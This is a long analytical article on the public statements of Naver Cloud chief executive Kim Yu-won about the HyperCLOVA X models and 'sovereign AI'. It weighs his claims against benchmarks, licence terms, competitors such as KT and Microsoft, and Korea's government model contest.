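# Kim Yu-won's public statements on Naver's HyperCLOVA X

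## The 2023 launch: a Korean model that customers adapt with their own data

Kim Yu-won is chief executive of Naver Cloud, the subsidiary of the South Korean internet company Naver that sells cloud computing and AI services. Naver Cloud also develops HyperCLOVA X, a family of AI models centred on the Korean language. Naver announced the family in February 2023 and released it that August, while Korean companies were still working out how to respond to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, launched in November 2022. Kim made the announcement and pitched HyperCLOVA X as a model that customers would adapt with their own data.

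Kim, born in 1971, has a master's degree and a doctorate in statistics from Seoul National University. He joined Naver (then called NHN) in December 2006 as head of its data information center. According to the career summary that Naver published with his appointment, he worked at NHN, the former NHN Entertainment, from August 2013 to May 2017, then returned to data jobs at Naver. He became co-chief executive of Naver Cloud in September 2022 and sole chief executive in January 2023. Yuri Choi's *Naver Cloud to Lead Global Growth Under Sole CEO Kim Yuwon* describes how Naver, at the same time, merged its CLOVA AI unit, the Papago translation service, the Whale browser and the Naver Works office software into Naver Cloud. Kim announced HyperCLOVA X about eight weeks after taking sole charge of both the models and the business that would sell them.

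A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. Naver's first was HyperCLOVA, the predecessor of HyperCLOVA X. When Naver (2021) presented it in May 2021, the company said it had 204 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, and that 97% of its training data was in Korean. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Naver researchers, describes a version with 82 billion parameters and a corpus of 561.8 billion tokens, nearly half of it from blogs. Kim Yu-won did not co-write the paper.

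Naver was already promising Korea "AI sovereignty" in 2021. The term "sovereign AI", which became common later, means AI whose models, data and infrastructure a country or organisation controls itself. Speakers differ on how much of it the country or organisation must also build, and Kim gave his own definition only later.

### Kim's keynote at DEVIEW

Kim opened DEVIEW, Naver's developer conference, on 27 February 2023 and announced HyperCLOVA X for July. In Naver's English version of the announcement (Naver, 2023), he called it "hyperscale AI that combines user data and HyperCLOVA" to give answers suited to the user's needs. Hyperscale AI is Naver's term for very large models. Kim expected individual services, businesses and "even countries" to build their own AI products this way. He was mainly addressing customers who wanted to build with the model rather than chat with it.

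Kim also told the conference that hyperscale AI "requires astronomical investments" and a willingness to take the risk, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils 'HyperCLOVA X'... "Creating a Massive AI Ecosystem"* (2023). He said Naver had the technology and infrastructure because it had spent steadily on research for twenty years. He pointed to a chip that Naver was developing with Samsung Electronics to make the service cheaper to run, and to an AI data centre that would soon open in Sejong, after an earlier one in Chuncheon.

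This is a fair explanation of why few companies could build such a model. It is much weaker as evidence that Naver's model was good, since a company can spend for twenty years and still end up behind. But the two halves of the speech fit together commercially, because if few companies can afford to build a large model, the rest will have to adapt one, and Kim was offering to supply it.

Naver's *A World Where AI Becomes Everyone's Competitive Edge* (2023), from the "Leader's View" series, carries the date of the keynote and appears to summarise it. It also mentions the release of HyperCLOVA X in August 2023 and the opening of the Sejong data centre in November, so somebody at Naver must have rewritten it afterwards. The text lists "sovereign cloud" (a cloud service that runs from a local data centre under local regulations) among Naver's strengths, but neither Naver's press release from the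 day nor the Asia Business Daily's report mentions it. Kim may well have talked about it in February, but a text from nine months later is poor evidence that he did.

One securely dated remark by Kim about sovereignty comes from 29 June 2023, at the inauguration of the Hyperscale AI Promotion Council, which the science minister attended. The Korea Software Industry Association had set up the council with 105 companies, and Naver Cloud and LG AI Research were its co-chairs. According to Naver, Kim promised that Naver Cloud would combine HyperCLOVA X with other members' technology "to maintain sovereignty in the global AI competition". He also wanted the council to gather the industry's complaints and get companies to build services together. Kim treated sovereignty as an aim that Korean firms share, but did not define it.

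### Who said what at DAN 23

In April, Kim said the model would launch at the end of July, in an interview for Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver set to launch upgraded Hyper Clova AI model this year* (2023). By 21 July Naver had moved the date to August, and it released the model on 24 August at DAN 23, a conference for partners and press in Seoul.

Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive of the parent company, gave the keynote. She argued that search and generative AI both aim to work out what a user wants and deliver it, so Naver's decades of running a search engine had prepared it for the new business. She also repeated the investment argument that Kim had made at DEVIEW and added a figure for research spending. Naver gives this as 22% of operating profit, but Maeil's *Naver unveils hyper-scale AI model HyperCLOVA X as new growth engine* (2023) gives it as 22% of operating revenue, which would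 be a much larger sum. She introduced CLOVA X, a chatbot that opened for public testing that afternoon, and Cue:, a search service due in September.

Sung Nako, head of technology for Naver Cloud's large models, made the boldest claims. In the Korea Times article *Naver's HyperCLOVA X offers enhanced AI experience*, Baek quoted him calling HyperCLOVA X the language model "that best understands Korean culture and context". At the press session, which the Asia Business Daily covered in *The Most Korean AI of Naver... "Won't Be Outdone by ChatGPT"*, Choi set the model apart from American competitors by its grasp of natural Korean and of the country's "social context, laws, and systems". Sung told reporters "we can verify that we are not behind OpenAI". He added that companies that depended on OpenAI or Google would pay more and get worse performance.

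Naver's release does not quote Kim Yu-won, and neither do the reports in the Korea Times, the Asia Business Daily and Maeil. The "Kim" whom the Korea Times quotes at length is Kim Yong-bum, the chief scientist who presented Cue:. Kim Yu-won's company had built the model, so he presumably approved of the message, but Choi and Sung made the launch-day comparisons.

### "6,500 times" more Korean

At DEVIEW, Sung, rather than Kim, gave the most quotable number of the launch year when he said that HyperCLOVA X had learned 6,500 times more Korean data than ChatGPT. Naver had already used the same figure in May 2021 to compare two different models, the original HyperCLOVA and GPT-3.

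The 6,500-fold ratio is plausible as a comparison of the Korean training data in the 2021 HyperCLOVA and GPT-3. Kim and colleagues put Korean at less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training data by character count. If 97% of HyperCLOVA's 561.8 billion tokens were Korean, it had about 545 billion Korean tokens. Dividing that by 6,500 gives about 84 million for GPT-3, which would be 0.02% of 420 billion tokens, the right order of magnitude for GPT-3's training data. The check is rough because it mixes characters with tokens, but it suggests that Naver's figure had some basis.

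The 2023 version has no such support. OpenAI had not published the data mix behind ChatGPT, and HyperCLOVA X's mix was very different from its predecessor's. Naver Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) lists about a third of the data as Korean, but not the total needed to compute a new ratio. The comparison may have changed from GPT-3 to ChatGPT because people treated the two as the same thing. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver AI Training Requires 'Korean Linguistics Knowledge'*, from the same month as DEVIEW, describes ChatGPT as a chatbot that runs on GPT-3.

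A later text by Naver, *HyperCLOVA X*, published on the European Commission website Futurium, returns to the comparison with GPT-3 but omits the word "Korean". It describes the training data as a whole as "6,500 times larger than that of GPT-3". That cannot be right, because it would mean more than a quadrillion tokens, and the entire HyperCLOVA corpus held about half a trillion.

Even a correct ratio would show little about quality, because its size comes mostly from how little Korean was in GPT-3's training data, and a model can carry over much of what it learns in one language to another. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models on 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams, on which guessing would score 25%. Polyglot-Ko, a 12.8-billion-parameter model trained only on Korean, scored 29.3% after training on at least 167 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version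 of Meta's Llama 2 scored 31.3%, although its training data had less than a hundredth as much Korean, roughly 1.2 billion tokens.

Llama 2 had had far more training overall. Korean text did help Yi-34B, a Chinese-English model, which rose from 43.9% to 50.5% on the same tests after further training on 40 billion tokens to adapt it to Korean. So the case for a Korean company's data is decent if the underlying model is already strong, but the ratio in Sung's speech doesn't show whether it is.

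### How Korean the model was

Naver Cloud's technical report describes a large model and a small one, and gives better evidence of the Korean specialisation than any ratio. The training data was roughly one third Korean, one third other languages (mostly English) and one third computer code. The Korean share was far below the 97% of 2021, but still very large by the standards of American models.

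The clearest advantage is in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, and the standard method, which developers designed around English, can split a single Korean syllable into three bytes. Naver's tokenizer first divides a sentence into its smallest meaningful units, then applies the standard method. On a sample of Korean documents, it needed 676 tokens on average, compared with 1,420 for GPT-4's tokenizer and 2,079 for Llama's. Naver's and GPT-4's tokenizers were nearly equal on English, and GPT-4's did better on code.

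Providers commonly charge by the token, so customers pay less for a document that uses fewer tokens at the same price per token. They can also fit more text into the model at once. Naver emphasized the cost, citing an experiment on Futurium in which processing Korean with GPT-4 cost 347% more than processing English.

Judging quality requires benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The table compares the scores of the large HyperCLOVA X model with those of its American competitors, in per cent.

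| Test | HyperCLOVA X | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAE-RAE (Korean language and culture) | 84.1 | 65.6 | 51.2 | not tested | Naver Cloud |
| KoBigBench (Korean knowledge and reasoning) | 78.7 | 78.4 | 58.0 | not tested | Naver Cloud |
| BIG-Bench Hard (English reasoning) | 53.5 | 64.3 | 46.0 | not tested | Naver Cloud |
| AGIEval (English exams) | 53.3 | 60.0 | 48.5 | not tested | Naver Cloud |
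| KMMLU (Korean exams) | 53.4 | 60.0 | 42.5 | 50.2 | Son and colleagues |

Averaged over the four tests, Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X is level with GPT-4 (67.4 against 67.1), well ahead in Korean and well behind in English. The Korean lead comes entirely from HAE-RAE, since the two models are practically tied on KoBigBench, which Naver made itself. Most of the HAE-RAE lead comes from vocabulary, where GPT-4 lacked much of what a Korean speaker knows. HyperCLOVA X scored 82% on loan words and GPT-4 38%; on standard Korean terms it was 87% to 44%. HyperCLOVA X also led on the history questions, by 94% to 80%. But GPT-4 read Korean just as well, with both models scoring 81% on reading comprehension, and it was slightly better on general knowledge.

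HyperCLOVA X did less well on KMMLU, where it came second overall among the four commercial models, behind GPT-4 and ahead of Google's Gemini Pro. Only about a fifth of the questions require specifically Korean knowledge. The rest cover subjects such as engineering and accounting, where general ability matters more. On Korean history, HyperCLOVA X had a clear lead over GPT-4, 44% to 35%, though both scores were low. Son and colleagues also asked some of the models to reason step by step on a harder subset of the questions. HyperCLOVA X improved from 17% to 27%, while a newer version of GPT-4 fell from 31% to 25%, mainly because its answers in the humanities and social sciences got worse.

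Four of the nine people who wrote *KMMLU* worked at Naver Cloud, so it is not a fully independent test. But their employer's model did not come first in the ranking they published, so favoritism is an unlikely explanation for the other results.

Unfortunately, Naver Cloud left KMMLU out of its comparison with GPT-4. It said it used a smaller set of tests because access to the commercial models was limited, but Son and colleagues had already published a KMMLU score for GPT-4, and Naver Cloud took its own model's score from the same work. Adding both scores would have reduced the average Korean lead from about nine points to about four, though the two teams tested different versions of GPT-4. Naver Cloud also left Alibaba's Qwen-72B out of its comparison with freely downloadable models on the Korean tests. HyperCLOVA X beat every model in that comparison, most of them by a wide margin, but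 Qwen-72B scored 50.8% on KMMLU, within three points of HyperCLOVA X.

Sung's assurance that Naver was not behind OpenAI holds against GPT-3.5 on all five tests. Against GPT-4, it holds for knowledge of the Korean language and Korean history but fails on most of the rest. The scores date from early 2024, some months after the launch, and all the models in the table have since had successors.

### CLOVA Studio and Neurocloud

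Kim had promised in February that customers would combine their data with the model. In October 2023, Naver (2023) announced two products for doing this. The announcement quoted the technology chief, Kwak Yong-jae, but not Kim.

CLOVA Studio is a development tool on Naver Cloud's platform. A company uses its own dataset to tune HyperCLOVA X for a particular job, then builds a service on the result. The tool had been in closed testing since February 2022, and more than a thousand companies and institutions had used it. The new model became generally available in CLOVA Studio on 18 October. Early users had built teaching-material generators, a careers chatbot and a document-drafting tool. A new feature let customers connect their services to a chatbot such as CLOVA X, so that the chatbot could, for example, make a booking or look up recent information.

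With Neurocloud for HyperCLOVA X, Naver installs and manages servers inside the customer's own data centre, on a private network that follows the customer's security rules. The customer can train the model without letting its data out. Naver described the buyers only as "data-sensitive companies", but banks and public bodies are the obvious candidates. A model tuned on a bank's loan files or a ministry's records on citizens would be useful to them, but those are also the data they can least risk sending to somebody else's servers. By September, Choi was making security part of the sales pitch. In Maeil's *Naver in prime position for hyper-scale AI B2B competition* (2023), she said security and business viability would decide the contest for corporate customers.

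The October announcement also makes clearer what "combining" data with a model involves. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example requests with good answers, and training adjusts the model to produce similar answers. Parameter-efficient methods do this by changing only a small set of parameters, which takes much less computation. The customer can also have people rate the model's answers and train it to produce more answers like those they rated highly.

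Sung had told DEVIEW that even small amounts of customer data would be enough, and there is good evidence for this on simple tasks. In 2021, Kim and colleagues trained a small add-on at the input of a 13-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, without changing the model itself. With 4,000 labelled reviews, it was right 90.7% of the time. A conventional language model needed 150,000 reviews to reach 91.1%, and another, trained on the same 4,000, reached 78%.

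But sorting film reviews is very different from answering questions about a bank's lending rules. Son and colleagues compared models before and after their makers tuned them for chat. The tuned versions usually did no better on the Korean exams and sometimes did worse, which fits earlier findings that tuning adds little knowledge. A customer with a few thousand examples could probably teach HyperCLOVA X to do a task, but teaching it the company's facts that way would have been much harder.

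## Sovereign AI as a sales argument, 2023 to mid-2025

Kim said at DEVIEW in February 2023 that "even countries" would build AI products with HyperCLOVA X, and by the end of the year he was pitching to them. In an interview with Reuters on 8 December 2023, excerpts of which Naver published, he argued that American and Chinese technology follows American and Chinese standards, and so fits badly with other countries' regulations and users. He said that many of those countries therefore want their own AI industries. Naver could help, he argued, because it had already built a large model around its own language, and it offered to build others "a customized AI that reflects their languages and cultures".

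The excerpts date an October 2023 event to "October of last year", so Naver must have edited them after the new year, and some of the wording may be the company's rather than Kim's.

Under a contract with Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Municipal, Rural Affairs and Housing, Naver would spend five years building and running a digital twin platform, a three-dimensional digital copy of Riyadh, Mecca, Medina, Jeddah and Dammam. Asia Business Daily's headline, *Naver Cloud's First Step with 'Sovereign AI' in Saudi Arabia*, already used the new label, but Naver had not sold the Saudis a language model. Kim's claim that countries wanted their own AI rested on what governments and companies in the region had told Naver during the negotiations. That is weak evidence, because prospective customers can express interest without committing to buy anything.

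Saudi Arabia kept buying digital twins from Naver, which finished three of the five cities in June 2025 and signed a contract for a second phase in May 2026. Naver's plans for an Arabic language model had produced no results by August 2026, according to Money Today's *Thai 'LLM' Development Completed…Naver AI Exports to Expand* (2026). Naver had agreed in September 2024 to develop the model, as Jeong reported in *Naver joins hands with Saudi Arabia to develop Arabic LLM*, and signed another memorandum on it in February 2025 with Rebellions, a Korean AI chip maker.

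### The "AI value chain" and Southeast Asia

In March 2025 Kim made the argument at GTC, the annual conference of the American chipmaker Nvidia, in a session called the Sovereign AI Summit. He described an "AI value chain" with six layers: AI services, training data, the language model, supercomputers, cloud computing and data centres. Naver worked in all six, so it could start from whatever a country or company already had. "Each country has its own unique circumstances that require tailored solutions," he said, according to Naver Cloud's *GTC 2025 highlights* (2025).

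Kim's best example was the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank. Naver Cloud used Neurocloud to install HyperCLOVA X there and trained it on the bank's financial data. He also cited Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, another Neurocloud customer, and CLOVA CareCall, which telephones elderly people who live alone to check on them. These cases show that Naver could serve cautious institutions at home, but they are much weaker evidence that a foreign government would buy a national language model from it.

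Naver (2025) planned to work with Nvidia to find partners in Southeast Asia for language models, infrastructure and applications, and aimed to have "tangible success cases within the year". In May, Naver Cloud signed an agreement with Siam AI Cloud, a Bangkok company that rents out computing on Nvidia chips. They planned to develop a Thai language model by the end of the year, then tourism AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user (*Naver Cloud, Siam AI Cloud sign deal to co-develop Thai-language LLM*).

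Naver Cloud finished the Thai model on time at the end of 2025 and published it for download. Money Today calls it the first paid project since Naver formally adopted its Southeast Asian strategy. Naver Cloud had also signed partners in Indonesia in 2023 and the Philippines in 2024, but it told the newspaper that both sides' priorities had since changed and that no work was under way. Kim therefore had one success, though Naver had spoken of several.

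### The Tech Meetup of April 2025

Kim made the case at greater length in Seoul on 23 April 2025, when Naver Cloud invited reporters to a "Tech Meetup". Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO* translates him as saying that sovereign AI was "not just a marketing term but an inevitable trend of the times". He said rivalry between the United States and China would make life harder for countries that could not develop and run their own AI, and pointed to Ukraine, whose wartime communications depended on American satellites. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver claims its open source HyperClova AI models can rival ChatGPT 4o* (2025) quotes him calling sovereign AI "a necessity directly tied to national security". In the Reuters interview he had talked mainly about regulations and culture.

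Ukraine is a good example of the risk of depending on a foreign supplier in a war. But Ukraine also got through a crisis with foreign technology that it could not have built in time, and Kim leaves this out of his argument.

Kim also said that, apart from the United States and China, Korea was "almost the only one" able to build sovereign AI. *AI sovereignty imperative for national security, Naver Cloud CEO says* (Yoo, 2025) reports the claim without the "almost". The qualified version is easier to defend because the French company Mistral also built its own language models.

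A reporter's question made the claim awkward for Naver in particular. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, had listed only one major Korean model, LG AI Research's Exaone. Sung Nako, not Kim, answered. Naver had complained about its omission the year before, he said, and had neglected to publish technical reports because it was concentrating on the technology. He promised one for May. (Naver Cloud had in fact published a report on HyperCLOVA X in 2024.)

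### KT, Microsoft and the meaning of "sovereign"

The sharpest exchange concerned KT, a Korean telecommunications company. In 2024 KT had announced that it would use Microsoft's technology to develop a "Sovereign Cloud" and "Sovereign AI" for public bodies and financial companies, as Asia Business Daily's *KT Forms Strategic Partnership with Microsoft to Develop "Korean-Style Services"* reports. The five-year deal was worth 2.4 trillion won and included a Korean version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which KT would get through Microsoft's cloud.

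Asked about this, Kim said that "simply importing foreign technology and rebranding it as sovereign is absurd". Bizhankook's *Naver's HyperCLOVA X Goes Open Source* translates the last word as "utter nonsense". He added that a nation whose fate depended on an order from the US president was not sovereign.

His answers that day in effect defined sovereign AI as AI that runs on domestic infrastructure, uses technology developed by domestic companies, and keeps working whatever a foreign government decides. This is stricter than Naver Cloud's own text on Futurium, which requires infrastructure and a model that let a country or company "fully own and control its data under its policy". With GPT-4o, KT could plausibly claim to offer control over data, but not domestically developed technology.

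Neither KT nor Microsoft seems to have answered Kim Yu-won directly, but KT had addressed the same objection six months earlier. Its chief executive, Kim Young-seop, said in October 2024 that there was "no need to worry too much", because Microsoft already served public bodies and banks in Europe while respecting their sovereignty. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Young-seop "Providing Fast Service While Protecting Sovereignty"*, he says KT's "survival strategy" is to bring in the best technology quickly while protecting sovereignty. KT and Microsoft would adapt the model to Korean data, laws and culture and build a cloud service that complied with Korean regulations.

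The two Kims were talking about different risks. KT's safeguards address who can see the data and which laws apply to it, but they do little to protect customers if the US government restricts the model itself. Kim Yu-won had the better argument on that risk, because losing access to GPT-4o would not disrupt a customer using Naver's model.

His own standard is hard to meet in full, though. Nvidia's machines made up the supercomputing layer of the value chain he had presented a month earlier. If the US stopped exports, Naver could keep using the chips it had but would struggle to train larger models. At GTC he had said sovereign AI needed "global platform leaders like NVIDIA", so he evidently accepted foreign chips but not foreign models.

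Exports are a bigger problem for the definition. Kim told the same press conference that Naver was looking for business in regions with "a very strong will for sovereignty" but without a strong technological foundation. Such customers have to import their AI, and to buyers in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, Naver is a foreign company too. The best defence is that Naver can hand over a model permanently, as it did in Thailand by publishing the result, whereas KT's customers would only have access to GPT-4o. That difference is real, but it depends on who holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), not on who developed it.

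KT moved some way towards Kim's position in July 2025, when it released Mi:dm 2.0, its own language model with 11.5 billion parameters. Jie (2025), in *KT upgrades Korean LLM, eyes sovereign AI lead*, quotes KT's AI chief, Shin Dong-hoon: "We have never believed in giving up on our technology." KT would keep working with Microsoft where it lacked the ability itself. Whatever KT thought of Kim's remark, it had a strong reason to have a home-made model, because the government was about to choose companies for its contest to build Korean AI models.

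Microsoft's view was further from Kim's. Mike Yeh, its head of policy and legal affairs in Asia, argued at a National Assembly forum that Korea should use its strength in semiconductors to bring AI into companies rather than build a standalone language model, according to DigitalToday's *Microsoft says South Korea should focus on corporate AI transformation*. Microsoft sells AI to companies, so it had a commercial interest in its advice, as Kim did in his.

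### Security rules for foreign clouds

Kim applied similar reasoning to cloud computing. Companies need a certificate from the state's Cloud Security Assurance Program to sell cloud services to Korean public bodies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft wanted the middle level of certification and had asked Korea to relax its rules on physically separating networks. Kim said they should meet Korea's standards, and that asking Korea to lower them was "crossing the line". The rules were "not trade barriers but necessary safeguards for critical infrastructure", he told reporters, and foreign companies could already sell freely to the private sector.

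This position is more moderate than the one on KT. An American company could meet a security standard by building separate facilities in Korea, and KT and Microsoft were trying to develop a service that did. But GPT-4o could not be sovereign by Kim's definition, even if it met every such standard.

Naver Cloud stood to gain from both rules, as Kim's own slides show. In June 2025 he gave a talk titled *AI가 이끄는 기술 패러다임 전환과 대학의 혁신 전략* (roughly, "The AI-led technological shift and universities' innovation strategy"). One slide puts demand for local providers at about 30% of a country's market for rented computing infrastructure, and lists government, finance, education and health care as the industries where regulation and security matter most. Naver Cloud would compete for these customers with American providers if Korea relaxed its rules, and with KT if the customers accepted a Microsoft-based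 product as sovereign.

Naver's interest in the existing rules also predated Kim's argument. In January 2023, a month before Kim announced HyperCLOVA X, his colleague Park Won-gi criticised a government plan to split the security certificate into three levels. Lee, in *Park Won-gi, CEO of Naver Cloud, "CSAP Reorganization Differs from Global Trends"*, quotes him as saying that it "seems to diverge from global trends". Kim may have been right about security, but given that interest, his word is not enough to show that the existing rules were the right ones. The reports of the event give no technical argument from him for physical separation.

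### The SEED models

Kim announced that day that Naver Cloud would publish three small models, named HyperCLOVA X SEED, on the download site Hugging Face. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, processes images and video as well as text. The 1.5-billion-parameter model handles text and follows instructions, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model is small enough for phones and household devices.

Kim gave a practical reason and a political one for releasing the models. Naver had been putting AI into its own services and most needed small models and reasoning models, he said, so it was releasing the small ones, which companies could use "without the burden of GPU resources" (Naver, *HyperCLOVA X to be Released as Free Open Source for Commercial Use*, 2025). GPUs are the expensive chips that run large models. He also wanted to strengthen Korea's "sovereign AI ecosystem", since no company could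 achieve sovereign AI alone. Startups would build on the models and the government would support them. He was fairly open about Naver's self-interest, telling Bizhankook that "Naver, too, can gain strength from this".

Sung said Naver used HyperCLOVA X in about 300 projects a year, and that roughly 40% of them ran on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer because a small model that does the job costs less. He also claimed that the new models rivalled GPT-4o in Korean. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Releases AI Lightweight Models as Open Source*, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5 on nine tests of image and video understanding, against 61.2 for GPT-4o and 56.6 for a similar-sized model from Alibaba. These published results are impressive for a model of its size, but they support a narrower claim than Sung's because the tests don't measure general ability in Korean.

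Naver described the release as open source and free for commercial use, but the *HyperCLOVA X SEED Model License Agreement* (2025) has two large exceptions. A company needs Naver's permission if its products had more than 10 million monthly users when the models came out. A company of any size also needs permission if it offers something "substantially similar" to a Naver product or in direct competition with one. Naver runs a search engine, a shopping service, maps, payments and a cloud business, so the second exception could apply to many of the startups that Kim hoped to help. Anyone who uses the models to improve another model and then releases that model must put "HyperCLOVA X" at the start of its name.

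These terms were still looser than LG's for Exaone, which at the time required permission for any commercial use. But in July KT released Mi:dm 2.0 with no restrictions on commercial use, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Shifts Focus from Big Tech Collaboration to In-House AI Development*. By then, developers had downloaded the SEED models more than a million times.

### HyperCLOVA X THINK

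Naver Cloud presented its first reasoning model in June 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing time but helps with hard problems. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the HyperCLOVA X team's technical report, describes a model that can either reason at length or answer straight away. The team trained it on about six trillion tokens of mostly Korean and English text, including Korean text that Naver's own models had generated on subjects where good material was scarce, such as law and history.

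The team taught the model to reason by giving it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The model tried each problem several times, and each attempt scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Training then made the more successful attempts more likely. The team dropped problems that the model always or never solved, because it could learn nothing from comparing attempts with identical scores. A separate reward encouraged it to reason in the language of the question, for example in Korean for a Korean question. Users can also limit how long the model reasons.

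The team compared THINK with Alibaba's Qwen3 and QwQ and with LG's EXAONE Deep. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the Korean knowledge tests. It omits a smaller Qwen3 model that THINK beat on all of them.

| Test | THINK | Qwen3 32B | QwQ 32B | EXAONE Deep 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU (Korean exams) | 69.7 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| CSAT (university entrance exam) | 83.2 | 81.9 | 84.7 | 69.7 |
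| KorMedMCQA (medical licensing) | 76.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| KoBALT (Korean linguistics) | 48.9 | 41.4 | 32.4 | 33.0 |
| HAE-RAE (language and culture) | 87.8 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| CLIcK (language and culture) | 80.1 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 62.2 |
| KoBigBench (knowledge and reasoning) | 85.9 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

THINK came first on every test except the entrance exam, and its lead was largest on language and culture, as the 2024 model's had been against GPT-4. The margins warrant caution because Naver Cloud ran many of the tests itself and cut off every model's reasoning at 4,096 tokens, which may have hurt rivals that tend to reason for longer. It also called the rivals similar in size without disclosing THINK's size.

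The report's general-knowledge test is more relevant to the sovereignty argument. The team asked three models the same questions in English and Korean, leaving out those that depend on culture. The published shares add up to 86.5% correct in English and 79% in Korean for THINK, and 89% and 85.5% for Qwen3 32B. So the Chinese model did better even in Korean when the questions were not about Korea. A Korean developer's advantage seems to lie in knowledge of Korea, which matters a great deal to some customers but hardly at all to others.

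These text comparisons included no American model, but the team did test an experimental version that could read images against OpenAI's models, on 206 science and mathematics questions from the Korean entrance exam. It scored 46.4%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 40.3% (a difference of about a dozen questions) and behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 50.9%. With reasoning switched off, its score fell by more than half, to 21.7%.

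The experimental version used SigLIP 2, a freely available encoder from Google, to turn images into numbers that the language model could process. Kim's own engineers described this foreign component two months after his remark about KT, in work they presented as a step towards "sovereign multimodal AI". Using one foreign component in an experiment was very different from relabelling GPT-4o, but a Chinese encoder in a later model would cause Naver a good deal of trouble.

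### Business software in Japan

Kim spoke quite differently in Japan on 9 July 2025, at a press conference for the tenth anniversary of LINE WORKS, Naver's workplace messaging software. In Naver's summary, he credits its success to knowing how the Japanese work. Many shop and sales staff have no company email address, and people dislike using their private messenger for work, so LINE WORKS put messages, calendar and email into one application that needs no training. It had led Japan's market for paid workplace messengers since 2017. Naver was now adding AI tools that transcribe speech, answer telephone calls and read documents.

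He also promoted CareCall, which the city of Izumo had recently adopted to check on elderly residents in place of visits or calls by social workers. He argued that AI had to move beyond technological competition and deal with real social problems.

Naver's summary does not mention sovereign AI. Kim might have avoided the subject because Naver was the foreign supplier in Japan, and CareCall asks old people about their health, eating and sleep. A Japanese competitor could have used his April speech against him almost word for word. The practical pitch also suited foreign markets better. LINE WORKS went on sale in Taiwan in October 2025, and more than 100 companies there had adopted it by the following August, according to Money Today.

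## Sovereign AI 2.0 and the government contest, November 2025 to January 2026

Kim described "Sovereign 2.0" on 6 November 2025 in his keynote at DAN25, Naver's annual conference in Seoul. In the translation in Bizhankook's *The Core is the Value Created by Technology*, he says that sovereign AI had so far meant technological self-reliance in language and culture, and that "Sovereign 2.0" would extend it to industry and daily life and make the country more competitive. He also said that Naver was building "vertical" AI models, each for a particular industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud*.

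Bizhankook lists the Bank of Korea, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and Daedong, the country's largest maker of agricultural machinery, among Naver Cloud's partners. Kim had already used the first two as examples in March, before he began talking about Sovereign AI 2.0, so the new label changed little for them. Daedong, as a manufacturer, fits the label better. Kim argued that makers of semiconductors, ships and cars could not simply buy an AI product, because they would have to do joint research with the supplier, collect data and share feedback.

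That is a good argument for a supplier that works closely with its customers, which may be easier for a Korean company in Korea, but it is a weaker argument for HyperCLOVA X itself. The model's best-documented advantage was its knowledge of Korea, and a shipyard needs general ability more. Kim was moving the pitch towards customers who needed that knowledge less and Naver's data, servers and engineers more.

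### 60,000 processors and the AI bubble

Naver had just agreed to obtain 60,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. At the press session after the keynote, Kim said that even this was "not enough" for Naver's language models, the AI in its own services and the industry models. He had no delivery date. He said that even if all the GPUs arrived overnight, Naver would still need data centres to put them in.

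When reporters asked about dependence on Nvidia, Kim replied that the whole world was trying to reduce it. He said Naver was testing chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI and would use them if they performed well. He said the same of chips from the American companies Intel and AMD, so he was still looking for alternatives to Nvidia, whether or not they were Korean. Naver had also signed a memorandum with Nvidia on "physical AI", which lets machines perceive a space and act in it, and Kim described Naver's role as a kind of bridge.

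They also asked whether AI was a bubble. Kim said he had been wary of this for some time. He said that AI must generate more value than it costs, and that what matters is what people do with it. He said this required lighter models, and that Naver had been preparing by working with companies and public bodies.

It's a sensible test, but Kim gives no revenues or costs in either report that would show whether Naver passed it. He also told the same reporters that Naver would invest "more boldly" than before. The two statements are compatible if customers buy the extra capacity, which people worried about a bubble doubted they would. Kim also saw the spending as partly a national duty. He called it "an act of patriotism" to provide stable infrastructure and keep electricity slightly cheaper than in other countries, and he welcomed the cooperation between companies and the government.

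### The contest to build a Korean model

Naver Cloud was by then competing in the government's Independent AI Foundation Model project. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) describe the project as a tournament in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. Fifteen consortia applied, ten passed a document review, and in August 2025 the science ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and to move the losers' resources to the winners.

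The whole budget was about $350 million, which Kan and colleagues call a rounding error compared with what American laboratories spend. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 processors from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three teams to use.

The project notice defined an independent model as a domestic one whose makers had done everything "from model design to pre-training", rather than fine-tuning a foreign model. Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training, when a model learns from general data. The ministry also required the model to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* explains that the ministry wanted Korea to be safe if an American or Chinese company suddenly raised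 its prices or withdrew permission to use its model. Kim had given very similar reasoning in April.

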